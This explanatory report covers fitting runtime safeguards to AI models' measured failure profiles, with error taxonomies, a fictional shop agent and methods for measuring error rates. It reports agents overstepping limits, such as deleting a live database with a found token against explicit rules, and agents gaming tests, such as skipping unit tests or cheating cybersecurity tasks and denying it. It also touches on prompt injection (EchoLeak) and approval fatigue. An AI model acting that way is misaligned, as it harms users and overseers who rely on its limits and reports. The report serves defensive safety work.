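# Tailoring Runtime Safeguards to the Failure Profiles of Particular AI Models

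## What a failure profile is and what a runtime safeguard does

A runtime safeguard is a check or limit that people or software apply to an AI model from outside while it works, such as a rule that a person must approve any refund above $100 before it goes out. A failure profile is the set of rates at which a model makes each kind of error on specified tasks under specified conditions. Two models can fail equally often but have very different profiles if one mostly invents facts and the other mostly takes unauthorized actions. It therefore helps to distinguish the error level (how often a model fails) from the error mix (how its failures divide among the kinds of error).

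OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, matches controls to use cases, such as one control for blocking disallowed requests and another for pausing before an agent cancels an order. The choice of control doesn't depend on which model is running. An operator who follows the guide ends up with a common set, meaning the same safeguards for every model. A tailored safeguard is one the operator adds, removes or adjusts because of one model's measured failure profile. Whether tailoring is worth the trouble is a practical question, since all checks cost money, take time and raise some false alarms, which are interventions on an output or action that was correct.

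### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text and outputs text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It can output a request to use a tool, such as a database lookup, but other software, called the harness, has to carry out the request. The harness also gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and runs it in a loop until the task ends. Some developers call the harness a scaffold. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop, but acknowledges that usage has not settled. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses a broader and simpler definition, in which the harness is everything except the model. That includes guardrails, another word for runtime safeguards.

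An agent is a model and a harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent tests both at once, and the same model can behave very differently with other prompts or tools. "Model A's profile" is therefore always short for model A's failure profile in a particular harness, on a particular set of tasks.

A version is one released model, and a family is the series of versions a developer releases under one name. For example, Claude Opus, from the AI company Anthropic, is a family, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are two of its versions.

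### Three kinds of error

Fabrication means stating as fact something the model has no basis for. On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources. *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, reprints his statement, in which he calls unverified AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation". This is not proof, and he does not name a model. Fabrication also includes inventing tool results and falsely reporting success. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

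Rule misstatement means giving someone a false account of a rule, policy or law. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to the airline's correct policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied, and the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada never explained what kind of program its chatbot was, so the case does not show a language model failing, but it still illustrates rule misstatement.

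Unauthorized action means using a tool to do something the user or operator has not permitted. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent hit a credential problem while working in a test environment, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold customers' data. Crane had configured explicit safety rules, but the agent did not follow them. The cloud host, Railway, later recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze on all changes.

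Such cases help to clarify the definitions, but nobody can work out a failure profile from them, because nobody knows how many citations, fare questions or coding sessions went well. They also leave the boundaries between categories unclear. A refund rule that a model invents is arguably both a fabrication and a rule misstatement, and anyone building a taxonomy of errors has to decide where to put it.

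### The safeguards a request meets

The first kind of safeguard is the operator's instructions, which tell the model what to do and what to avoid. They are easy to add and can in principle prevent any kind of error, but nothing enforces them, as PocketOS discovered. In tests on six models, *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that guardrails outside the model always outperformed a defence written into the instructions.

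Retrieval adds source text, such as the current refund policy, to the model's input before it answers. This helps when the model lacks a fact it needs, but does little when the model misreads text it already has.

An output check examines the answer before the user sees it. A check that compared the Air Canada reply with the page it linked to could have caught the contradiction. When there is no source to compare with, the check has much less evidence to use. It also cannot undo an action the agent has already taken. In OpenAI's toolkit, output checks run only on the agent that produces the final answer, so they don't examine the work of earlier agents in a chain.

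A tool-call check examines each action the model proposes before the harness executes it. Filters built for text are a poor substitute. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, assesses a command to erase a whole disk by the words around it rather than by the fact that the erasure is irreversible. A tool-call check can stop a wrong action, but it can't stop the model from telling a customer something false.

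Permissions limit what the agent can access, whatever the model outputs, but they cannot distinguish right from wrong uses of a permitted tool. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to everything in the company's account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. Deletions through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to both. This protects a database from mistakes by any model or engineer, not just Claude Opus 4.6, so it belongs in the common set of safeguards. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues more generally that runtime filtering alone usually cannot make an agent safe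 once it has broad access to tools.

Human approval pauses the run until a person accepts or rejects a proposed action. The person can catch errors that no rule covers, but only if they are still reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) stopped it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic tool-call check blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so the study may overstate the automatic check's advantage. Those limitations don't as easily explain the decline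 over a session, which fits the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People do seem to review more carefully when decisions are larger and less frequent, as Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes.

Logging records what the agent did. It doesn't prevent errors by itself, but it lets people find them afterwards, and it is needed to measure a failure profile from real use. The log has to include results as well as messages, because otherwise an agent that says it booked a flight but didn't will appear to have succeeded.

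Operators also fit safeguards to things other than errors. A model that is good at breaking into computers may need limits on that ability even if it never makes a mistake, because a user could do harm with its help. Other safeguards depend on who is using the model. Railway lets administrators switch off certain actions for everyone else in a workspace, and OpenAI directs people who do authorized security work to Trusted Access, its scheme for approved access to its models. As a rough test, a failure profile is the wrong guide to a safeguard if the operator would still want that safeguard when the model correctly did exactly what the user asked.

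### A fictional deployment

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a customer-service agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that act, and this agent has both. It looks up orders and the returns policy, and it can cancel orders, transfer customers to a person, and issue refunds of up to $100 after verifying the customer's identity. The shop handles 10,000 conversations a month, and in 2,000 of them the agent proposes a refund or a cancellation. The agent could run on model A or model B in the same harness. The numbers below are invented, and no conversation contains more than one error.

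| Failed conversations per month, with no added safeguards | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 180 | 60 |
| Rule misstatement | 90 | 90 |
| Unauthorized action | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

The error level is 3 percent for both models, so a buyer who compared only totals would see no difference.

Now let the shop consider having a supervisor approve all 2,000 refunds and cancellations, at two minutes each. That takes about 67 hours a month whichever model is running. If the supervisor stops half of the unauthorized actions, the shop avoids 15 errors with model A and 75 with model B. Each avoided error then costs nearly four and a half hours of work with A, and a little under one hour with B. (Half is generous. At the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's testers managed, the supervisor would stop about 4 and 20.)

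The alternative is to check the model's output against the shop's records and policies. If this check catches half of all fabrications and misstated rules, it stops 135 errors with model A and 75 with model B. The output check is clearly the better choice for model A. For model B, the two safeguards stop the same number of errors, so the choice depends on their costs and on how much worse a wrongful refund is than a wrong statement.

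A model-by-safeguard interaction occurs when the same safeguard helps or harms one model more than another. The supervisor in this example catches the same share of bad actions from both models, so the interaction comes entirely from the difference in their error mixes. An interaction could also arise if one model's bad actions were harder to spot.

### Four conditions for tailoring to pay

Safeguards cost something to run and can raise false alarms, so the shop has a reason to tailor them to each model instead of switching on all of them for both. Tailoring is worthwhile only if four conditions all hold.

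1. The models differ. Cursor, the company behind the coding agent of that name, computes its baselines for tool errors separately for each model, because different models may get tool calls wrong at different rates. A difference in level alone argues mainly for more or less of the same safeguards. Choosing different ones takes a difference in mix.

2. The operator can measure the difference. Model A takes an unauthorized action in 3 of every 1,000 conversations and model B in 15. A trial of 50 ordinary conversations would turn up none at all about 86 percent of the time with A and 47 percent of the time with B. So a shop that ran this trial on both models would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing two clean records, and would miss a fivefold difference.

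3. The difference lasts long enough to act on. Engineers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle, and they added resets to the harness to compensate. With Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness the behaviour was gone, and the resets had become "dead weight". The resets were an aid to performance and not a safeguard, but a tailored safeguard could go stale in the same way.

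4. The remedy that works depends on the error. If one check caught every kind of error equally well, the mix would not matter and every operator would buy that check. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents automatically, pairs kinds of failure with candidate safeguards. For agents that gave in to instructions planted in outside content, it suggests tracing where each instruction came from and holding back high-risk actions that originate outside. Nine cases stand behind that pairing, and a candidate safeguard still needs a trial to show that it works better on this error than a general check would.

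## Sorting errors into classes that point to a remedy

Someone has to sort errors into kinds before an operator can match safeguards to them. Fabrication, rule misstatement and unauthorized action are categories based on what a customer or manager would see. They don't identify the cause of an error, and the best remedy often depends on the cause. Researchers who study human error faced this problem decades ago, and at least one taxonomy for AI agents borrows directly from their work.

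### Four schemes for human error

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He sorted about 1,000 incidents by where the path from intention to action failed. Some slips begin with a misjudged situation. One user of an experimental text editor tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode, which destroyed the whole manuscript and made the damage impossible to undo. Norman calls this a mode error. Other slips occur because the wrong routine takes over, as when a driver who means to stop at the fish store follows the usual route home. Still others occur because a routine starts at the wrong moment, as when a runner who was counting steps answered a stranger's "Good morning" with "Thirty-three". The scheme does not cover bad decisions about what to do.

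The remedy for slips is a change in design, because the person already meant to do the right thing. Norman's follow-up paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, derives principles of system design from the classes of slip. For the text editor, a designer could display the current mode more clearly or make the command reversible. The Soviet Union lost its Phobos 1 satellite after a ground controller left one letter out of a command, and Norman argued that designers should guard against such omissions the way they guard against electrical noise. People also need feedback, because they can't catch a slip unless something shows them that the result differs from what they meant.

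Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols*, divided behaviour into three levels by how much thinking it takes. The university handout *Types of Error* describes skill-based behaviour as so well practised that it is almost automatic, rule-based behaviour as recognizing a situation and applying a stored rule, and knowledge-based behaviour as working out goals and plans by reasoning. Lecture slides by Johnson list three typical errors at the rule-based level: misclassifying the situation, applying the wrong rule, and recalling the right rule incorrectly. A written copy of the rule would help someone who recalls it incorrectly, but not someone who has misclassified the situation. Rasmussen and Vicente, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, based a remedy on the levels by proposing interfaces that support all three without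 forcing people to think harder than the task demands.

The psychologist James Reason built on Rasmussen's model (*From Rasmussen to Moylan*, blog post, 2026). Ellis, Severyn and colleagues (2025) summarize his classes in *OntoPret*. A slip is a failure of execution, a lapse is a failure of memory, a mistake is a flawed plan or judgement, and a violation is a deliberate departure from procedure, such as a shortcut. The natural remedies are better design for slips, reminders for lapses, better information or training for mistakes, and enforcement or different incentives for violations. These pairings are plausible, but only trials can show whether they work. Reason also warns, in his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, that the situation matters at least as much as the person's psychology in triggering an error.

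The aviation industry uses the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which classifies the circumstances that contributed to an error as well as the error itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes its four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organizational influences. The levels help identify who should act. If a pilot's error followed from badly planned operations, retraining the pilot would not fix the planning.

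### Four schemes for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues apply the idea of a chain of causes to AI agents. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors, the causes closest to the incident, by the function that failed: observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution.

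Their example is a coding agent that adds payments to a web application. Overlooking part of the existing code is an observation error, and failing to grasp that subscriptions require recurring bills is an understanding error. Building a card form when a safer ready-made one exists is a decision-making error. Leaving out the code that handles failures is an execution error. Different people can use the wider categories to choose different fixes. After a prompt injection, in which outside content carries hidden instructions, a developer might improve input filtering while an operator blocks websites known to contain malicious text.

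*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether they appear in an agent's reasoning, its planning and coordination, or system execution. The team labelled 841 errors in 148 logged runs of agents that searched for information or fixed software bugs. Of these, 353 (42 percent) were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. System execution errors, such as a missing access key, were rare, and a better model would not fix most of them. *TRAIL* also separates invented facts from invented tool results, which helps in choosing safeguards because an operator can check a claimed tool result against the log but needs another source to check a fact.

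*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of fourteen failure modes in systems where several agents work together. To build it, six expert annotators examined seven such systems on more than 200 tasks.

| MAST group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognizing when to stop |
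| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The groups suggest broad remedies, such as clearer role descriptions for design failures and an independent check for verification failures.

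*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines the findings of 27 papers and merges more than sixty named error categories into six clusters: tool calls, planning under constraints, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety under attack or unclear instructions, and flaws in the measurements themselves. An operator can tell from the first five clusters roughly where in a run to put a check. The sixth covers faults in the tests rather than errors by an agent.

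Albayaydh and colleagues find the overlap between independently built taxonomies reassuring, though they accept that another team might draw the boundaries differently. Some of the overlap is loose. For example, they match MAST partly to their measurement cluster, but MAST's verification failures occur when agents don't check their work, which is quite different from a faulty benchmark.

### Symptoms, steps and causes

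These schemes classify errors by symptom (what an observer can see), step (the point in the run where the error occurs) or cause (the reason for it). The cognitive errors of Ezell and colleagues are proposed causes, while the clusters of Albayaydh and colleagues are mostly steps. TRAIL and MAST mix all three. Their symptoms include formatting errors in TRAIL and repeated steps in MAST, and their causes include misinterpreting a tool's output in TRAIL and losing the conversation history in MAST.

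One symptom can have several causes, as Cemri and colleagues acknowledge. An agent may lack a fact it needs because another agent withheld it, because the first agent ignored the other's message, or because the system lost the conversation history. An operator who records only "missing information" won't know which of these to fix.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) avoids this problem by giving each error two labels. One label records which of eight stages the agent had reached, such as retrieval or finalization. The other records the main fault, from a list of 18. Faults of evidence clustered around verification and finalization, and faults involving the task's constraints clustered around decision-making. With both labels, an operator can see where to put a check and what it should look for.

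Some classes also depend on the harness. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that act for different parties and hold private information. Three MAST modes, including loss of the conversation history, have no counterpart in its taxonomy because they presuppose a shared process. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies when an agent should consult a stronger model, notes that several MAST modes can occur only if agents communicate. A count of zero for one of those modes may therefore reflect the harness rather than the model.

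### What can stand in for intention

Reason's scheme is harder to transfer from people to models because it separates mistakes from violations by what the person intended. People can at least report their intentions. Norman relied on such reports for his theory of slips, using incidents that someone had written down immediately, where possible with a note of what the person had been thinking. A model's log contains inputs, outputs and tool calls, but no intentions. Ezell and colleagues avoid this problem by treating cognitive errors as observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind.

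An operator can do the same by using logs to answer four questions. Was the rule in the model's input? Did the model restate it correctly before acting? Did it get the relevant facts right? Did its action match the decision it had just stated? If a model restates a rule correctly and then breaks it, supplying the rule again is unlikely to help, whether or not models have intentions.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in its taxonomy of ten failure modes. "Insufficient context" means that the model never received essential information, and "context miss" means that it overlooked information it had. "Instruction unfollowing" means that the model did not follow its instructions, and "action mismatch" means that its actions contradicted its reasoning.

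Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, which provides uneven evidence for these distinctions. If a model correctly restates a rule there, the rule was available to it, but a missing restatement is much weaker evidence that the rule was unavailable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which written reasoning did not always reflect the process behind an answer, and other research in which penalizing models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. An explanation after the event is weaker evidence still, because the model produces it in response to a new prompt. In the PocketOS case, the agent's statement that it had violated every principle it was given was little help to investigators in determining why it had deleted the database.

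When the log is inconclusive, it can help to replay the case with the same model version and harness, changing one thing at a time. If moving the rule to the top of the instructions stops the error, the model had probably overlooked the rule. The operator can also replay the case several times without changes. An error that appears in 2 of 20 identical runs looks more like a slip than a consistent misreading of the rule, which should appear in most of them.

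### An agent that refunds against policy

Suppose the furniture shop accepts refund requests within 30 days of delivery. On day 45, a customer requests a refund for an $80 lamp, explaining that an illness in the family caused the delay, and the agent grants it. The agent's permissions allow the refund because the amount is below the $100 limit. Classified by its visible outcome, the error is an unauthorized action. A coder using TRAIL would probably label it "instruction non-compliance", and one using MAST would probably choose "disobeying the task specification". Neither label identifies a safeguard, because at least four different failures could have produced the refund.

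| Reading of the error | What the log would contain | Safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not have the rule | No returns policy in the model's input, or an outdated one | Retrieval of the current policy, with refunds blocked if it is missing |
| It misread the rule | The correct policy, followed by a wrong account of it, such as counting from the date of the complaint | A separate check of the claim against the policy text and the delivery date |
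| It stated the rule correctly and went ahead | A remark that day 45 is too late, then a decision to pay because of the illness | A supervisor's approval for any exception |
| It decided to refuse but paid anyway | A conclusion that no refund is due, followed by a call to the refund tool | A comparison of the stated decision with the tool call |

If the policy was missing, the fault is largely in the harness, and other models would probably fail at the same point. The choice of model may still matter, because a more careful one might have looked for the policy or asked someone. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study, NoisyToolBench, in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing details instead of asking the user. The coder should therefore record that the policy was missing and how the model responded.

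The shop's database holds the delivery date, so a fixed check in the refund tool could reject the late claim without anyone diagnosing why the agent erred. When a rule is that easy to encode, the fixed check is the better choice and belongs in the common set. Diagnosis is more valuable when applying a rule requires judgement, such as deciding whether a lamp was faulty on arrival. It is also more valuable when the error can spread beyond refunds, since an agent that misreads the policy may misinform customers who only ask about it.

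Ezell and colleagues find the same ambiguity in EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to extract confidential data. They could not determine from public information whether the model failed to distinguish the malicious commands from the user's requests or identified them and complied anyway. They conclude that investigators would need detailed logs, the model's reasoning traces and documentation of Copilot's defences.

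### Where cheating on tests belongs

Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that planned in its chain of thought to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. If someone had told the agent to run the tests, the case would most closely match what Reason calls a violation, since the written plan makes an accident unlikely. If the instructions said only to get a passing result, the agent broke no stated rule. The cause would then lie in the task definition, which Ezell and colleagues class as a contextual factor, or in a training reward that favoured passing by any means, which they would usually class as a system factor.

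The visible outcome needs its own label. Skipping or altering tests against instructions is an unauthorized action, and then telling the user that the code passed is a fabrication. One run can include both. A clearer instruction may be enough when the task was vague, but when an agent planned its way around a clear instruction, a better safeguard is for the harness to run the tests itself, from a copy the agent cannot edit.

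### How well coders agree

A class is useful only if different people would put the same error in it. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Cemri and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 on 15 runs, but only after three rounds of coding. Kappa was 0.79 on systems that were not used to build the taxonomy, which is a better guide for an operator who wants to apply MAST to a new agent. A language model acting as coder reached a kappa of 0.77 against the experts. *Ask Your Advisor* reports 87.5 percent exact agreement on the primary MAST label, uncorrected for chance. That would correspond to a kappa of 0.79 if chance agreement were 40 percent, and 0.69 if it were 60 percent.

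Deshpande and colleagues also report high agreement for TRAIL, but their evidence is weaker because reviewers checked existing labels instead of coding the runs independently, and people who can see a label may be inclined to accept it. The reviewers checked 63 runs and changed 5.63 percent of the steps in one dataset and 5.31 percent in the other. Only about 29 percent of TRAIL's steps contain an error, so if all the changes fell on those steps, the reviewers revised nearly a fifth of them. Invented statements were among the labels they changed most often, which is a concern for anyone measuring fabrication.

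Causes seem harder for models to code than visible patterns. Bi and colleagues planted known faults in successful runs, so they knew the cause of each failure. GPT-5.1 on its own attributed 18.15 percent of failures correctly, partly because models tend to confuse symptoms with causes. A more structured method reached between 28 and 54 percent on the planted faults. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges could disagree about detailed causes even when they all had the same final response and correct answer. Newer models may do better, but an operator should test them against human coders before relying on their labels.

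Coding errors can hide differences between models. In the furniture shop, model A made 30 unauthorized actions a month and model B made 150. If coders mislabeled 15 percent of each kind of error, split evenly between the other two kinds, they would count about 46 unauthorized actions for A and 139 for B, and a fivefold difference would look like a threefold one. Coders who know which model they are reading could introduce a worse problem by finding the errors they expect.

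### A short coding procedure

The following procedure adapts the two-label method of Wang and colleagues to failure profiles.

1. Draw a random sample of runs from each model and remove the model's name. Include runs that succeeded, because Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9 percent of those.

2. Find the earliest step at which an error affected the result. Ignore failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent corrected.

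3. Label the outcome as a fabrication, a rule misstatement or an unauthorized action. An invented rule counts as a rule misstatement. If a run contains several errors, record them all and mark the earliest as primary.

4. Label the cause, and copy out the part of the log that supports the label. The options are that the rule or fact was missing, that the model overlooked or misread it, that the model stated it correctly and went against it, that the action contradicted the stated decision, or that the cause is unclear. Coders should use "unclear" whenever the log would support two readings.

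5. Have two people label every run independently, and calculate kappa separately for outcomes and causes before they settle their disagreements. Models can suggest errors for people to check. Wang and colleagues had two models propose errors in each run and two experts verify them.

6. If agreement on causes is poor, merge the causes that coders confuse or replay the disputed cases. If it remains poor, choose safeguards by outcome alone.

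## Measuring one model's failure profile

Once an operator can sort errors into classes, it can count the errors in each class. To turn a count into a rate, it also needs to know how many times that kind of error could have occurred. That number depends on which tasks the operator runs and how.

### Setting up the runs

The tasks should match the deployment in subject, difficulty and proportion. The furniture shop's best source is its own past conversations, with personal details changed and the refund tool connected to a copy of the order database so that no money moves. Difficulty is easy to get wrong because simple requests are the easiest to turn into tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never took the shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more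 often on harder variants. A test built from simple returns could therefore miss errors that appear when a customer has received half an order, lost the receipt and wants to cancel the rest.

The shop can deliberately depart from the real proportions when it chooses test tasks. In the fictional figures, every unauthorized action occurs among the 2,000 monthly conversations in which the agent proposes a refund or a cancellation. If those make up half of the test tasks instead of a fifth, the shop sees two and a half times as many unauthorized actions for the same effort. It then has to weight the two groups by their real shares before it reports a rate for all conversations.

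Everything else stays fixed: the model version, the harness, the instructions, the tools and the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. If a tool-call check blocks wrongful refunds during the test, the shop should count the blocked attempts as errors. Otherwise it will measure the model and the check together, and may conclude that the model doesn't need the check.

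A model can respond differently to the same input, so the shop runs each task several times, say five. Coders then label every run from the log and the final state of the database. The model's own account of what it did is a poor substitute for these records. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

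### Failures inside successful runs

Coding only the failed runs would save time but miss many of the errors that matter. ShellBench, a benchmark released on 24 November 2026, covers 100 everyday office tasks in simulated workspaces, where some of the documents, emails and spreadsheets conflict or are out of date. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* gives the results of 53,100 runs across 12 models and five harnesses. Of these runs, 26,151 met the benchmark's correctness requirements, but 2,589 of those (9.9 percent) broke a safety requirement. Across all runs, 8,340 had at least one safety failure, so a reviewer who opened only runs that failed on correctness would miss 31 percent of the unsafe ones. In one task, reconciling freight invoices, 214 of 531 submissions broke a requirement about payment recommendations, for example by recommending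 payment of the same invoice twice.

The 9.9 percent failure rate is uncertain because an AI judge graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and it agreed with human labels on 89.9 percent of 278 decisions. When the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. A judge that errs on a tenth of its decisions could in principle produce much of a 9.9 percent failure rate through grading errors alone.

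An audit of every run in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a larger gap on cybersecurity tasks. When they were not told to avoid cheating, 22 models passed an average of 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent legitimately. In the other passes, the models cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the testing equipment. The furniture shop would have a similar problem if it measured success by customer satisfaction, since a customer who gets a refund against policy is likely to be pleased.

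### Choosing the denominator

Two rates for the same kind of error can differ greatly because their authors divided by different things. AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, is a good example. It consists of factual questions on a broad range of topics, and a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

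hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports this rate as 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

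It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59 percent of questions wrong, because the denominator leaves out every question that it answered correctly. The conversion requires the model's accuracy, meaning the share of all questions that it answers correctly:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The table applies this formula at three accuracies, which are assumptions for illustration and not the models' scores.

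| | Hallucination rate | Wrong share at 40% accuracy | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 35% | 24% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

A more accurate model can guess more freely and still give fewer wrong answers. If Opus 5.5 had an accuracy of 50 percent, it would be wrong on 25 percent of all questions, and Astra would be wrong less often than that if its accuracy were above about 58 percent. It may well be, since Artificial Analysis ranks Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the test. Matching Argon would be much harder. Argon can't be wrong on more than 4 percent of questions whatever its accuracy, and Astra would need an accuracy above 93 percent to do as well.

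A third possible denominator is the number of questions the model chose to answer. At 60 percent accuracy, Astra would be wrong on 24 percent of all questions but on 28 percent of the ones it answered, and the 28 percent figure is the one that matters to someone reading an answer.

The right measure depends on the safeguard. A source check examines every answer, so the share of answers that are wrong determines how many errors each check can catch. The hallucination rate is a better guide to what the model will do when retrieval finds nothing, and therefore to whether the harness should make it decline. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy twice the weight of hallucination avoidance in its overall index. For a shop whose agent answers from order records and a written policy, though, either measure gives only a rough indication of how often the agent will fabricate.

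Comparisons of cheating rates also depend on the denominator. In Kouremetis's study, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating. He compares this with an audit by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3 percent of its logs from a cybersecurity benchmark called Cybench. But NIST's figure is a share of all runs, including failures. Kouremetis's figure on that basis is 15.4 percent, so the gap is about fiftyfold instead of more than a hundredfold. The rest of the gap may come from the newer models, the tasks, or the thoroughness of the audit.

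Researchers who study agents often count errors per step, where a step is one message or tool call. In *Taxi*, a report on a system for analysing agents' logs, Dar (2026) compared four older models on the same job. Each model judged whether warnings from an automated code scanner pointed to real security flaws, using the same harness and at most 20 steps per run. The comparison covered 2,737 warnings, 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps. A decision model, which answers narrow questions with probabilities instead of text, scored a sample of 11,760 steps for local mistakes. An automated procedure then sorted the 594 highest-scoring steps into categories.

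| Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool arguments | 8.7 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Repeating a call that had failed or already been answered | 2.6 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Drawing a conclusion from a lookup that failed or came back empty | 0.0 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Inefficient investigation | 16.8 | 27.0 | 17.6 | 13.6 |

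The models differ in both the kinds and the number of mistakes they make. Inefficient investigation accounts for 60 percent of Claude's mistakes in the table but 28 percent of those by Gemini 3 Pro, which had more trouble with tool arguments. Only the mistakes in the third row come close to fabrication, and a shop would care far more about those than about inefficient investigation.

Dar describes the rates as lower bounds, because the procedure categorized only the top-scoring 5 percent of the sample. Comparing models also assumes that the decision model was equally good at spotting each one's mistakes. Measuring errors per step makes an agent that takes many steps look more reliable. With an average of 8.3 steps per run, DeepSeek's 5.6 per 1,000 steps would be about 46 per 1,000 runs. An agent that made the same number of bad conclusions in twice as many steps would have half the rate per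 step, but the user would be no better off.

The furniture shop can make the same mistake. Model A takes an unauthorized action in 0.3 percent of all conversations, or 1.5 percent of those in which it proposes a refund or a cancellation. Model B's rates are 1.5 percent and 7.5 percent. If one supplier quotes A's rate for conversations with such a proposal and another quotes B's rate for all conversations, both will quote 1.5 percent.

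### How precise a rate is

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 test conversations on each model, in their real proportions, and happens to see exactly the expected number of errors. Another 1,000 would give somewhat different counts. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95 percent of such samples. The textbook formula for an observed rate p in n runs is

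p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This works badly when errors are rare. For model A's 3 unauthorized actions, it gives a range from −0.04 to 0.64 percent, and a negative rate is impossible. Wilson's formula handles small counts better. With z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

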